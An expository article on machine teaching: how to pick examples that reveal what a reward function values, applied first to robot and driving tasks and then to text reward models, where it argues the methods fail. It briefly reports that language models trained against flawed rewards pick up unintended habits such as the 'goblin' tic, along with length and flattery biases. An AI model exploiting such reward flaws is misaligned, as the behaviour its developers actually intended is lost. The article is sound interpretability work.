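# Choosing Examples That Reveal a Text Reward Model: Why the Methods of Robot Teaching Break Down

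## Showing people what a reward function values

A reward function is a rule that scores behavior, and a higher score means the behavior counts as better. In reinforcement learning, a system tries actions and shifts toward those that score well, so the reward function largely determines what the trained system does. Engineers can write the function by hand when the goal is easy to state, as in a game with points. For harder goals, they fit it to data, usually human demonstrations or human judgments about which of two behaviors is better. Often nobody can describe the resulting function, even though anyone can run it.

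A person can still learn what such a function favors by looking at examples, such as ten cases in which it ranked one behavior above another. The examples have worked if the person can then predict which behavior the function ranks higher in other cases. Many sets of ten would teach very little, so someone has to choose them carefully, and roboticists have developed methods for doing so. Developers of language models face the same task with reward functions that score text, but several of the roboticists' assumptions do not hold for those functions.

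### Safety against speed

*Enabling Robots to Communicate their Objectives* (Huang, Held and colleagues, 2017) begins with a passenger in a self-driving car that must change lanes before a right turn. The car brakes suddenly and merges behind another car. Passengers will expect the braking if they know that this car puts safety far above speed, but otherwise it may frighten them.

Safety and speed enter the car's reward through features. A feature is a measurable property of a behavior on which the reward may depend, such as the distance to other cars. A linear reward is a weighted sum of features:

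R = w₁f₁ + w₂f₂ + … + wₙfₙ

The weights determine what the car does. Suppose merging behind the other car scores 3 on distance and 1 on speed, while cutting in ahead of it scores 1 on distance and 3 on speed. With a weight of 2 on distance and 1 on speed, merging behind earns 7 and cutting in earns 5, so the car brakes and merges behind. With the weights swapped, merging behind earns 5 and cutting in earns 7, so the car cuts in.

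Huang and colleagues gave their simulated car a reward function with five features: closeness to the other car, acceleration, deviation from the starting speed, turning, and distance from the goal. The weights were −64, −0.1, −1, −0.1 and −0.5, all negative because each feature measures something to keep low. The researchers chose these weights to produce a car that was not overly cautious about other cars, though the −64 might suggest a timid driver. Nobody can judge the driving style from the weights alone, because the researchers normalized the last four features to run from 0 to 1 but not the first.

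Huang and colleagues want the passenger to have a qualitative understanding of the trade-offs, good enough to anticipate what the car will do in unfamiliar traffic, and this does not require knowing the weights. On an empty highway, a careful car and an aggressive one both hold their lane at the speed limit, so the passenger learns nothing about how either weighs safety against speed. The passenger learns much more from a drive in which the car speeds up and cuts in front of another one.

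### Inverse reinforcement learning, turned around

Inferring a reward function from behavior is an established problem called inverse reinforcement learning. *Understanding Learned Reward Functions* (Michaud, Gleave and Russell, 2020) defines it as a program observing what a person does and inferring a reward function for which that behavior would be optimal. Huang and colleagues reversed the roles, so that a passenger has to infer the car's reward function, and an algorithm picks the drives that should help the passenger most. They assumed that the passenger already knows which features matter and has to learn only their weights, and they left the problem of agreeing on the features to future work.

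A machine's designers can still need examples to show people what its reward function values, even with the function in front of them. *An Overview of Machine Teaching* (Zhu, Singla and colleagues, 2018) describes a geologist who can tell igneous from sedimentary rock at a glance but cannot transfer that skill directly into a student's head, and so picks good samples instead. Machine teaching is the study of how a teacher who already has the answer should choose examples for a learner. It also covers teachers who can recognize every correct case but cannot write the rule down, which is roughly the position of a developer who holds a trained reward function.

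A teacher can reduce the number of examples a learner needs, and the effect is clearest on a number line. Suppose a learner must find a cutoff between 0 and 1 to within 0.001, where every point below the cutoff is labeled "no" and every point above it "yes". Zhu and colleagues calculate that the learner would need about 1,000 randomly chosen labeled points. A learner who can ask for the label of any point needs about 10, because each answer can halve the remaining interval. A teacher who knows the cutoff needs to show only two points, one just below it and one just above.

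In *On the Complexity of Teaching*, Goldman and Kearns gave the name "teaching dimension" to the smallest number of examples that singles out the target among all the rules the learner is considering. *The Teaching Dimension of Linear Learners* (Liu and Zhu, 2015) works it out for cutoffs on the whole numbers from 1 to 10. If the rule is "9 or more", the examples "8, no" and "9, yes" exclude every other rule, so the teaching dimension is 2. If the answer is "no" for all ten numbers, the single example "10, no" is enough.

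The number of examples needed depends on the learner as well as the rule. If the cutoff can be any real number, no finite set of examples can teach it exactly to a learner that keeps every rule consistent with them, because a gap remains between the nearest "no" and the nearest "yes". Liu and Zhu point out that two examples are enough for a learner that always picks the midpoint of the gap. Zhu and colleagues describe a learner that must find the slope of a line through the origin. One point on the line is enough if the learner uses ordinary least squares, the textbook method of fitting a line. A learner that shrinks its estimates toward zero will get the wrong slope from that same point, so the teacher has to place the point off the line to compensate. A very small set of examples therefore relies on an assumption about how the learner reasons, and when the learners are human, the teacher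 does not know their learning rule.

### Reward models for text

A text reward model takes a prompt and a response and returns one number. It starts as an ordinary language model, whose last layer turns the hidden state (the model's internal representation of the text) into probabilities for the next token (a word or part of a word). *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the paper on OpenAI's InstructGPT, replaced that layer with one that outputs a single value. According to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), the usual design today applies a small linear layer to the hidden state at the final token.

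Taken literally, that design is a linear reward. The weights are those of the last layer, and the features are the coordinates of the hidden state, typically thousands of them. Huang and colleagues note that assuming a linear reward loses no generality, since the features can be arbitrarily complicated. With text, however, these coordinates have no names. A reader, meaning the person who studies the examples to predict the model's other choices, therefore has no list of features to watch, whereas passengers can be told to watch the distance to other cars.

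The training data consist of comparisons. Annotators see two responses to the same prompt and mark the better one. The Bradley-Terry formula turns the scores r of responses A and B to a prompt x into a probability that A wins:

P(A beats B | x) = σ(r(x, A) − r(x, B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Equal scores give 50 percent, a lead of one point gives 73 percent, and a lead of three gives 95 percent. Training adjusts the model so that the formula assigns high probability to the choices annotators made.

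*Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (Shinoda, Nishida and Nishida, 2026) gives an example in which the prompt asks why leaves change color in autumn. One response is long, has phrases in bold and includes a made-up "autumn hormone"; the other is short and correct. The reward model FsfairX gave the false response −3.0312 and the correct one −3.0468. That order is wrong, but by the formula the gap of 0.0156 gives the false response a 50.4 percent chance of winning, barely more than even.

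The minus signs in those scores mean nothing, because the formula uses only the difference between two scores. Take any reward r and add an amount c(x) that depends on the prompt alone:

r′(x, A) − r′(x, B) = [r(x, A) + c(x)] − [r(x, B) + c(x)] = r(x, A) − r(x, B)

Every predicted probability stays the same, so no amount of comparison data can distinguish r from r′. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) states the general result as a lemma and treats all rewards that differ only by a function of the prompt as equivalent. A score of 5 for a poem and 2 for tax advice therefore does not establish that the model rates the poem higher, because the two respond to different prompts. The natural example to show a reader is a response pair: two responses to one prompt, with the higher-scoring one marked.

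In practice, the scores are less arbitrary than the algebra allows them to be. In *Poolwise*, Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026) pooled responses to many prompts, kept the 30 percent with the highest scores, and checked how helpful human annotators had rated them on a scale from 0 to 4. Six reward models selected sets that averaged 3.20 to 3.33, against 2.83 for a random selection. Subtracting from each score the mean score of separately generated responses to the same prompt doesn't change the rankings within a prompt, but it lowered the averages by 0.07 to 0.33 points. The drop was 0.15 to 0.33 for the three models that had learned from pairwise comparisons, so their raw scores did contain some information for comparing responses across prompts. But the training formula doesn't guarantee this, so it may not hold for another model.

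### Why anyone would want to look

A language model trained against a reward model learns to produce whatever scores well, including things its developers never meant to reward. Michaud and colleagues give the example of a program that learns a reward from human drivers. The brake indicator on the dashboard lights up whenever a driver brakes, so the program learns to reward braking when the light is on, even though drivers don't brake because of the light. Michaud and colleagues also argue for examining the reward as well as the system trained on it. When a trained system misbehaves, the fault may lie in the reward or in the training that followed, and it is often impossible to tell which from the system's behavior alone. Another reason to examine the reward is that a goal can be much simpler than the means of reaching it.

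OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes a case in which comparing outputs revealed what a reward favored. Use of the word "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175 percent after GPT-5.1 launched in November 2025, and it rose again with later models. The "Nerdy" personality, an optional style for the chatbot, produced 2.5 percent of all responses but 66.7 percent of the mentions of "goblin". Staff then compared outputs from training that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with outputs for the same task that did not. The reward meant to encourage the Nerdy style scored the outputs with those words higher in 76.2 percent of the datasets audited. OpenAI removed that reward and filtered the creature words out of its training data, but GPT-5.5 had already begun training and showed the habit too.

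OpenAI does not specify what computed the Nerdy score, so it may not have been exactly the kind of reward model described above. The audit compared responses to the same prompt, and it depended on knowing which words to look for. OpenAI investigated the model's verbal tics after users complained that it was too familiar in conversation, and a safety researcher who had noticed a few mentions of goblins asked to have the word added to the checks. Developers may never think to check for less conspicuous preferences. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, still found problems with length, flattery and overconfidence in five high-quality reward models. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) traces some leanings to the language models from which developers build reward models, before annotators have compared any responses.

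### Listing features or showing behavior

*Explaining Reward Functions to Humans for Better Human-Robot Collaboration* (Sanneman and Shah, 2021) divides explanations of a reward function into two groups. Feature-based explanations list all the features and their weights, list only the most important ones, or merge features into broader concepts. Behavior-based explanations show what the reward leads to, such as the best and worst drives in a driving task, or short clips of moments when a wrong action would reduce the reward most.

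A list is more direct than demonstrations, and it may be enough when it is short and its terms are familiar. Sanneman and Shah expect lists to work better in simple settings and demonstrations to work better in complex ones, though in this paper these are hypotheses for a planned experiment. They also warn that people may be unable to keep many features in mind at once, may not understand what the features mean, and may fail to work out what the machine will do even if they understand every weight. The −64 in the driving study is a small example of that last problem.

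For text, the two approaches can be combined. *RewardExplainer* (2026) started with 50 response pairs scored by the reward model RM-Mistral-7B, generated possible mechanisms behind the scores for each pair, and filtered these with counterfactual tests. The result was a list of six mechanisms, including redundant elaboration and polished language. Such a list is easy to read, but it can only contain mechanisms that a person or program proposed. Response pairs can reveal a preference that nobody proposed, but two responses usually differ in many ways, and the reader has to notice which difference affected the scores.

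### Four steps

Teaching a reward by example takes four steps, all of which Huang and colleagues followed in their driving study. The first is to fix the features, because without them there is no way to tell which differences between examples matter. Huang and colleagues used five. The second is to gather candidates. They used 21,216 simulated highway situations and computed the car's best drive for each one they considered. The third is to model the reader by assuming what a person will conclude from each example, which lets an algorithm rank one set of examples above another. The fourth is to test what people learned. Huang and colleagues took people who had watched the chosen drives, showed them four possible drives for each of several new traffic situations, and asked which one best matched the car's driving style.

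## How robot-teaching methods choose their examples

To choose examples well, a program needs to know precisely what a reader can learn from each one. This is simple when the reward is linear, because a comparison rules out every set of weights under which the losing behavior would have won. The main selection methods all use this fact and differ in how they measure the sets of weights that remain.

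### What one comparison rules out

Suppose a robot chooses behavior A when it could have chosen B. If it optimizes a linear reward, A must earn at least as much as B:

w₁f₁(A) + … + wₙfₙ(A) ≥ w₁f₁(B) + … + wₙfₙ(B)

Collecting the terms on the left turns this into a condition on the weights:

w₁[f₁(A) − f₁(B)] + … + wₙ[fₙ(A) − fₙ(B)] ≥ 0

This is a half-space constraint. Each possible set of weights is a point in a space with one axis per feature. The points where the left side equals zero form a flat boundary through the origin, which is a line for two features and a plane for three. The true weights lie on the boundary or on the side where the winner scores higher.

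In the driving example, merging behind the other car scored 3 on distance and 1 on speed, and cutting in scored 1 and 3. If the car merges behind, then 2w(distance) − 2w(speed) ≥ 0, so distance weighs at least as much as speed. Distance could still weigh so much that the car would wait for an empty lane instead of merging. Suppose waiting scores 3.4 on distance and 0 on speed, and the car merges behind anyway. Then −0.4w(distance) + w(speed) ≥ 0, so distance weighs at most 2.5 times as much as speed. The two constraints leave a wedge of possible weights that includes the true ones, 2 and 1. Further comparisons can narrow the wedge but cannot determine the scale of the weights, because 20 and 10 produce the same driving as 2 and 1.

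A robot's demonstration usually contains many comparisons at once. Cakmak and Lopes (2012), in *Algorithmic and Human Teaching of Sequential Decision Tasks*, reason that a robot that takes action a in situation s must value it at least as highly as every other action b available there:

w · (μ(s, a) − μ(s, b)) ≥ 0 for every b

Here w is the list of weights, and μ(s, a) lists the expected feature totals if the robot takes action a in state s and then behaves optimally. Later steps count for less in these totals. With a discount of 0.9, for example, each step counts 0.9 times as much as the one before. The dot means multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the products.

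*Machine Teaching for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Brown and Niekum, 2019) gives an example in which a robot must reach the top-left cell of a grid with two rows and three columns. The middle cell of the top row is gray, and the others are white. Starting from the top-right corner, the robot takes the longer route through the bottom row instead of crossing the gray cell. With a discount factor of 0.9, this route is optimal only if the penalty for a gray cell is at least 2.539 times the penalty for a white one. That single demonstration narrows the possible reward weights to exactly those for which the robot's behavior is optimal everywhere on the grid. From the bottom-right corner, the two routes are equally long, so avoiding the gray cell shows only that gray is no better than white.

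A teaching set is a set of examples that, like the demonstration from the top-right corner, leaves only rewards equivalent to the true one. A reader who picks any of the remaining weights will make the right predictions, unless the weights are all zero. All-zero weights satisfy every constraint, but the resulting reward doesn't favor anything. Brown and Niekum assume that the learner never settles on such a reward when another one fits.

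### Three comparisons that settle thirteen

The same reasoning works for a toy reward model that grades text on three features, with weights of 0.8 for correctness, 0.5 for length and 0.2 for flattery. Two responses to a prompt can differ by −1, 0 or 1 on each feature, which makes 27 patterns, including one where the responses don't differ. Swapping the two responses only reverses the signs, so the other 26 patterns give 13 distinct comparisons.

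A reader who knows the features but not the weights needs to see just three of them. Write C, L and F for the weights of correctness, length and flattery:

- Flattery alone: when nothing else differs, the more flattering response wins. So a = F is positive.
- Length against flattery: a longer response beats a more flattering one. So b = L − F is positive.
- Correctness against length and flattery together: a correct response beats one that is both longer and more flattering. So c = C − L − F is positive.

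The winner's lead in each of the other ten comparisons is a sum of these three quantities. For example, if two responses differ only in length, the longer one leads by L = (L − F) + F = b + a. Both a and b are positive, so the longer response must win.

| Winner's lead | In points | As a sum |
|---|---|---|
| L | 0.5 | b + a |
| L + F | 0.7 | b + 2a |
| C | 0.8 | c + b + 2a |
| C + F | 1.0 | c + b + 3a |
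| C − F | 0.6 | c + b + a |
| C + L | 1.3 | c + 2b + 3a |
| C + L + F | 1.5 | c + 2b + 4a |
| C + L − F | 1.1 | c + 2b + 2a |
| C − L | 0.3 | c + a |
| C − L + F | 0.5 | c + 2a |

The reader needs all three comparisons, because each one rules out a wrong grader that the other two do not. A grader with weights 0.8, 0.5 and −0.2 differs from the true one only on the comparison of flattery alone. One with weights 0.8, 0.2 and 0.5 differs only on length against flattery, and one with weights 0.6, 0.5 and 0.2 differs only on correctness against the other two together. The teaching dimension is therefore 3.

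Bharti, Wright and colleagues (2023) prove the general rule in *Optimally Teaching a Linear Behavior Cloning Agent*. Some patterns of difference are not sums of other patterns, and a teaching set needs all of these and nothing else. Their learner copies behavior without inferring a reward, but it also scores actions with a weighted sum, so the geometry is the same. In one example, a board has six slots that may hold diamonds, and the learner must pick the diamond with the most edges, or the rightmost of these if there is a tie. Two of the 15,624 possible boards are enough to teach this. On one, the best diamond is in slot 1 and a diamond with one edge fewer is in slot 6, which shows that one edge outweighs five slots. The other has a tie, which shows that further right is better.

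A teaching set is complete only for the range of comparisons it was built from. For example, the reader of the three grader examples still doesn't know the weights. Weights of 10, 2 and 1 would produce the same winner in all 13 comparisons, but not if one response could be longer by two units. The true grader would then score a wrong response with that extra length above a correct one, since 2 × 0.5 is more than 0.8, while a grader with weights of 10, 2 and 1 would score the correct one higher.

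### Removing as much volume as possible

Cakmak and Lopes measure a learner's uncertainty by the volume of weights that remain possible. They confine the weights to a cube, draw many random points from it, and count how many satisfy every constraint so far. For each starting position, their algorithm works out the robot's best route and counts how many of the surviving points that route would eliminate. It adds the route that eliminates the most points to the set of examples, and repeats until few enough points survive. If several routes from a position are equally good, the algorithm first picks the starting position whose routes eliminate the most points on average, then picks the best of a sample of routes from there.

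They tried this on maps with three features. When two kinds of terrain carried the same penalty, the algorithm chose a single demonstration, starting from the farthest point at which the two paths to the goal were equally long. When one terrain carried a higher penalty, the demonstration started where the extra length of one path roughly balanced the extra penalty on the other. The most informative demonstrations were choices between nearly equal options, because a robot facing an easy choice would behave the same way under many different weights. With two goals on the map, one demonstration was not enough, because a learner could explain the route as avoidance of the other goal. A learner that saw demonstrations from random starting positions needed about 16 times as many to do equally well on the one-goal tasks, and about 8 times as many on the two-goal tasks.

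For the toy grader, the three comparisons in the teaching set leave 1/96 of the cube. But volume is a poor guide to the first choice. Any flat boundary through the center cuts a cube in half, so all 13 comparisons look equally good at the start. Ten of them are redundant once the reader has seen the other three, and a selector that begins with one of the ten will show at least four comparisons.

### Why choosing one at a time works

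Finding the best set means trying every combination. The toy grader has only 286 possible sets of three comparisons, but the 21,216 driving situations in the study by Huang and colleagues have about 1.6 trillion sets of three. The selectors avoid this search by being greedy, which means that at each step they add the example that helps most and never remove it.

Greedy selection works reasonably well because examples have diminishing returns. An example rules out the same weights whenever the reader sees it, but earlier examples may already have ruled out some of them, so an example never becomes more useful by coming later. Mathematicians call this property submodularity. It guarantees that the greedy set removes at least 63 percent of the volume that the best set of the same size would. To see why, suppose the best set of k examples would remove a volume V. At any point in a greedy run,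 adding all k of those examples would bring the total removed to at least V, so one of them must remove at least 1/k of the shortfall, meaning the difference between V and the volume removed so far. The greedy choice removes at least as much as that example. After k steps, the shortfall is at most (1 − 1/k)ᵏ of V, which is always less than 1/e, or about 37 percent.

Cakmak and Lopes write the guarantee as G(greedy) ≥ (1 − 1/e) G(best), but they define G as the negative of the remaining volume. Under that definition, the inequality would mean that the greedy set leaves less volume than the best possible set, which is impossible. The guarantee makes sense only if G is the volume removed. They sketch a proof for robots with a single best action in each situation. For robots with several best actions, they say only that the loss will be small if the algorithm comes close to the best demonstration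 at each step.

### Covering a list of constraints

A small remaining volume does not guarantee that a learner will behave correctly, and the right stopping point differs from task to task. Brown and Niekum also found cases in which the volume is misleading. If two actions are equally good and the learner sees both, the two resulting constraints point in opposite directions, so the weights must lie exactly on the boundary between them. With three features that boundary is a plane, which has no volume, so the algorithm stops even though a whole plane of weights remains possible.

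Random sampling also becomes less reliable as the number of features grows. Suppose the examples have established the sign of every weight and the order of the weights by size. With three features, that leaves 1/48 of the cube, or about 21,000 of a million random points. With ten features, there are 1,024 combinations of signs and 3,628,800 possible orders, so the expected number of points left is about 0.0003. Once no points are left, no further demonstration can lower the count, and the algorithm stops too early. Brown and Niekum tested this on six-by-six grids with a million sample points, fixing one best action per cell to avoid the problem of ties. With ten or more features, volume minimization consistently chose too few demonstrations.

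Their own method, Set Cover Optimal Teaching (SCOT), does not use volumes. It first computes the robot's optimal behavior and lists every half-space constraint that follows from it. It then goes through the list and deletes each constraint that the others already imply. It can check each one with a linear program, a standard kind of optimization problem that computers solve quickly. For the toy grader, this step would reduce 13 constraints to three. Next, SCOT generates demonstrations from every starting position and notes which of the remaining constraints each one covers. Finally, it repeatedly adds the demonstration that covers the most uncovered constraints and stops when none are left, so it needs no threshold.

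Brown and Niekum compared the methods on 20 random nine-by-nine grids with eight features. Each example was a state-action pair, meaning one cell and the robot's best move from it. A program then inferred a reward from the chosen pairs. The researchers measured how much true reward the program lost by acting on the inferred reward (the policy loss) and the share of cells where it chose a wrong move.

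| Selection method | Pairs shown | Policy loss | Wrong moves | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SCOT | 17.2 | 0.001 | 0.7% | 1.0 |
| SCOT, keeping implied constraints | 66.7 | 0.001 | 0.6% | 12.4 |
| Volume, 10 million points | 8.5 | 0.555 | 18.6% | 10,291 |
| Volume, 10,000 points | 3.9 | 1.722 | 44.1% | 248 |
| Random pairs | 17.7 | 0.015 | 10.1% | 0.0 |

Volume minimization chose smaller sets because it stopped before it had chosen enough examples. Even with ten million sample points and nearly three hours of computing, it did much worse than SCOT did in a second. It also did worse than random selection, though the random sets were about twice as large. In this test, SCOT used almost as many pairs as random selection, but the learner made a wrong move in 0.7 percent of cells instead of 10.1 percent.

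Brown and Niekum state that, if demonstrations contain no errors, SCOT is "a (1-1/e)-approximation" to the problem of finding the fewest demonstrations for three standard kinds of learning program. This cannot be taken literally, because 1-1/e is about 63 percent, and no teaching set can be smaller than the smallest one. The result they cite is that a given number of greedy choices covers at least 63 percent of the constraints that the best set of the same size would cover.

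Bharti and colleagues prove that finding the smallest set of examples is NP-hard, which means that no known algorithm does it quickly in every case. They also state that the greedy set is at most log(|A| − 1) times as large as the smallest, where |A| is the number of available actions. This formula fails when there are few actions. With three actions, the factor is below 1, but the greedy set cannot be smaller than the smallest set. The textbook bound for greedy covering is 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/m, where m is the largest number of constraints that one example can cover. On a grid with four moves, an example covers at most three constraints, so the greedy set is at most 1.83 times as large as the smallest. A response pair covers only one constraint, so the factor is 1, and the greedy method finds a smallest set once it has deleted the implied constraints.

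### Raising the probability of the true weights

Huang and colleagues describe the reader in terms of probabilities. The reader starts with some degree of belief in each candidate set of weights w and updates it after every drive:

P(w | drives 1 to n) ∝ P(w) × P(drive 1 | w) × … × P(drive n | w)

The symbol ∝ means "proportional to". The factor P(drive | w) is how likely the reader would consider that drive if the car's weights were w, so it contains the whole learner model. For a reader who reasons exactly, it is 1 if no other drive would earn more under w, and 0 otherwise. Each drive then rules out every candidate w for which the factor is 0, as a half-space constraint does.

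The selector has access to the true weights. It computes the car's best drive in each traffic situation, then adds the drive that most raises the probability the reader assigns to the true weights. It stops after ten drives, or earlier if no further drive would help.

For the toy grader, suppose the reader considers four candidates equally likely: the true weights and the three near-misses that each differ from them on a single comparison. Each example in the teaching set eliminates one near-miss, so the probability of the true weights rises from 25 percent to 33, 50 and then 100 percent. None of the other ten comparisons would change it.

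Huang and colleagues call their greedy selection "near-optimal" for readers who start with equal belief in all candidates and eliminate them outright, but they give no approximation factor. Their argument relies on diminishing returns, which hold for the number of candidates eliminated but not for the probability of the true weights, which rises by 8 points, then 17, then 50 in the toy case. Greedy selection chooses examples in the same order under either measure, because eliminating more candidates always raises the probability more. But the guarantee is weak when stated as a probability. If there are 1,000 candidates and the best set would eliminate every wrong one, a greedy set of the same size is guaranteed to eliminate only 632, and the true weights might then have a probability below 0.3 percent. Huang and colleagues claim no guarantee for readers who lower their belief in a candidate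 without eliminating it.

For an exact reader, the selector chose a single drive, because every other candidate would have led to at least slightly different driving in that situation. A person might not notice the difference, so the researchers also modeled less exact readers.

The main strength of the Bayesian selector is that researchers can replace its learner model, whereas volume minimization and SCOT have the exact reader built in. However, the selector needs a list of candidate weights that includes the true weights, and it provides no information about weights missing from the list.

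### More environments and other kinds of feedback

A single environment, like the empty highway, may not reveal some weights, however many examples are drawn from it. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (Larian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) proves that even unlimited feedback from one environment is sometimes not enough to rule out rewards that fail in another. This happens when the behaviors possible in the first environment never differ along some direction in feature space, but those possible in the second do.

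Hierarchical SCOT (HSCOT) therefore selects examples in two stages. It first picks environments greedily until together they can supply every constraint on its list, then picks individual pieces of feedback within those environments. Besides demonstrations, it accepts comparisons between two behaviors, corrections to a robot's attempt, and emergency stops, which imply that halting was better than continuing. If the person giving feedback never makes mistakes, each of these becomes a half-space constraint on the difference between the preferred behavior and the rejected one.

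Larian and colleagues keep the linear reward in HSCOT and also assume that all environments share the same features and true weights. The extension therefore gives more examples to choose from, but the reader must already know as much as before.

They find that demonstrations and comparisons have different strengths. On a small grid with two features, a single demonstration left only a thin wedge of possible weights, because it contrasts the robot's choice with every alternative. Comparisons left a much wider range at first and came close to demonstrations only after 15 to 20 examples. With unlimited feedback, comparisons narrow the weights further than demonstrations do, except in degenerate environments, because they can also rank two bad behaviors, which demonstrations of optimal behavior never do. Response pairs are comparisons, so a text reader should expect to need more of them than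 demonstrations, though they can also show how the model ranks poor responses.

Each test of HSCOT used 50 simulated environments, 10 of which were held out. Learners taught by HSCOT lost no reward on the held-out environments in a simple grid world, whichever type of feedback they received, and almost none in a grid with lava. Learners that received the same amount of randomly chosen feedback lost more in both. HSCOT did less well in an appendix example that used only emergency stops, where the average loss across the 50 lava grids was 0.188. With demonstrations in the simple grid world, HSCOT drew on an average of 4.3 environments, compared with 5.2 for random selection.

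The comparison leaves out SCOT, so it does not show how much choosing environments first helps. Larian and colleagues describe deleting only duplicate constraints from the list before covering it. SCOT deletes every constraint that the others imply, and in the earlier test on 20 grids it needed almost four times as many examples without that step. HSCOT's teaching sets may therefore be larger than necessary.

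### What the methods take for granted

All these methods assume the reader knows the features. In the toy grader, seeing the longer response win rules out weights only for a reader who is already thinking about length. A reader who attributes the win to politeness or formatting will infer a different constraint from the same pair, and the selector cannot represent that.

Assuming that a reward is linear in its features can mislead a reader, though Cakmak and Lopes, like Huang and colleagues, say that the assumption loses no generality. Suppose a grader rewards length in correct responses and penalizes it in wrong ones. A reader who assumes linearity and sees the longer of two correct responses win will infer that the weight on length is at least zero. After seeing the longer of two wrong responses lose, the reader will infer that the weight is also at most zero, and conclude that length doesn't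 matter, when it affects both scores. Adding a fourth feature, "length if correct", makes the reward linear again, but then the reader has to know about that feature too.

The selectors also need a pool of cases they can search. The toy grader, the grids and the driving study each have a finite list. SCOT also needs the full list of constraints to identify which ones are redundant. For continuous spaces, where no full list exists, Brown and Niekum propose sampling starting positions and covering the constraints that arise from them. The resulting set covers every constraint from the sample but may miss constraints that arise in other situations.

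Finally, volume minimization, SCOT and HSCOT assume a reader who reasons exactly. To predict that a correct and longer response beats a flattering one, the reader of the three grader examples must in effect add up c + 2b + 2a. A linear program does this easily, but Huang and colleagues' experiments with human participants give reason to doubt that people do.

A reader can also infer more from the examples than the constraints contain. Brown and Niekum built a learning program that takes into account that a teacher chose its examples. In one test, the program received a single route through a row of orange, white and black cells. A standard learner rated several explanations equally likely. The new program favored the explanation that orange and black were equally good and both better than white, because under any other preference a good teacher would have shown a different route. In a simulated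 ball-sorting task, it learned faster from SCOT's demonstrations than the standard learner did. If human readers reason like this, they may need fewer examples than SCOT shows them, but they may also read meaning into randomly chosen examples.

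## What goes wrong when the features are not known

The linear assumption does not seem limiting, since the features can be as complex as one likes. Huang and colleagues defend it on these grounds, and Brown and Niekum call it "not restrictive" for much the same reason.

The defense is correct, but it proves less than it seems to, because more complicated features leave less to teach by example and require the reader to know more beforehand. Any reward R, however complicated, is linear if R itself is the only feature, with a weight of 1. One response pair is then enough to teach the reward, because the reader only has to learn whether the weight is positive or negative. But a reader who can compute this feature for a new response can already compute the reward and needs no examples.

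The defense works for the driving study because a passenger can see how close two cars are and how sharply one turns, but a reader cannot see the features that make a text reward linear.

### Linear in features without names

A text reward model usually satisfies the linear assumption as it stands. Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *BIASREDUCER*, write the score of a response x to a prompt q as

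r(q, x) = w · h(q, x) + b

Here h is the hidden state, w is the last layer's weights, and b is a constant that cancels when we compare two responses. An algorithm such as SCOT could therefore return a valid teaching set for w.

The set would be useless to a human reader, who can't look at two responses and see that one has a higher value on coordinate 2,071. That coordinate may not correspond to anything a person would recognize. If we replace h with Mh, for any invertible matrix M, and adjust the weights to match, every score stays the same, so the scores give no reason to treat one set of coordinates as the real features. We can even choose M so that the whole reward is on a single coordinate, which brings back the feature R.

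Liu and colleagues had to train a separate encoder to get coordinates that stood for properties such as length and confidence. They tied one coordinate to length using word counts and deliberately lengthened or shortened responses.

### At least one pair per feature

Even a reader who could perceive every coordinate would need a great many examples. Suppose there are k features, and the comparisons in the pool span all k dimensions, so that every possible change to the weights affects the lead in at least one of them. Now show the reader m pairs, with m smaller than k. Each pair supplies one list of feature differences, winner minus loser. Call these lists d₁ to dₘ. Because there are fewer than k of them, some direction u is at right angles to them all:

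u · d₁ = u · d₂ = … = u · dₘ = 0

Adding any multiple of u to the true weights w leaves the leads in these pairs unchanged:

(w + tu) · dᵢ = w · dᵢ for every number t

But the pool contains another pair, with differences d, for which u · d is not zero. A large enough t with the right sign makes (w + tu) · d negative. The weights w + tu then fit every example the reader has seen but predict the wrong winner for that pair. A teaching set therefore needs at least k pairs.

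The toy grader meets this bound, with three features and three pairs. A reward model whose hidden state has 4,096 coordinates needs at least 4,096 pairs, which would take a reader about 68 hours at one minute per pair. The number may be higher, because with three or more features the region of possible weights can have more sides than features, and each side requires its own pair.

The bound assumes that the reader must get every comparison in the pool right. A reader who accepts occasional mistakes may need far fewer pairs, especially if a few directions account for most of the differences in score. The pool may also span fewer dimensions than the hidden state has. But neither makes the coordinates easier to perceive, so the reader still has to work with a short list of recognizable features.

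### Teaching risk

*Teaching Inverse Reinforcement Learners via Features and Demonstrations* (Haug, Tschiatschek and Singla, 2018) studies what can happen when a learner lacks some of the features. The teacher knows the true reward and demonstrates a task. The learner perceives only some of the features, or only certain mixtures of them, and tries to match the teacher's totals for what it perceives.

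Their simplest example is a row of five cells worth −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 and 1. The learner perceives only whether it is in the middle cell. The best behavior is to go to the right-hand end and alternate between the two most valuable cells. The learner can't distinguish this from going to the left-hand end and alternating between the two worst cells, because both behaviors visit the middle equally often. So it could match the demonstration perfectly, as far as it can tell, and still collect the lowest possible reward.

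A teacher who wants to avoid the worst case should demonstrate a behavior that is less than optimal. If the teacher alternates between the middle cell and its right-hand neighbor, the learner might mirror this and alternate between the middle cell and its left-hand neighbor, which is a much less serious mistake than the worst case.

Teaching risk measures how much of the reward the learner cannot perceive. Scale the true weights w so that their squares add up to 1, and call a direction v hidden if moving along it changes nothing that the learner perceives. Then

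ρ = the largest value of w · v over all hidden directions v of length at most 1

When the learner simply lacks some of the features, this reduces to

ρ = √(sum of squared weights of the missing features) ÷ √(sum of squared weights of all features)

It is 0 if the missing features have no weight and 1 if they have all of it. In the row of five cells it is 1, because the only cell the learner recognizes is worth nothing.

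Haug and colleagues prove that the learner's true performance differs from the teacher's by less than

ε/σ + ρD

The number ε limits how far the learner's feature totals may be from the teacher's, as the learner perceives them, and D is the greatest distance between the feature totals of any two behaviors. The factor σ converts perceived differences into real ones, and it equals 1 if the learner perceives some of the features exactly and the others not at all. The proof splits the difference between the two behaviors' totals into a visible part and a hidden part. The visible part is shorter than ε/σ, and since w has length 1, it changes the reward by less than ε/σ. The hidden part is at most D long and changes the reward by at most ρ per unit of length.

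More demonstrations can reduce ε but do not affect the teaching risk, ρ, so Haug and colleagues conclude that demonstrations alone cannot give a reasonable guarantee unless something limits that risk.

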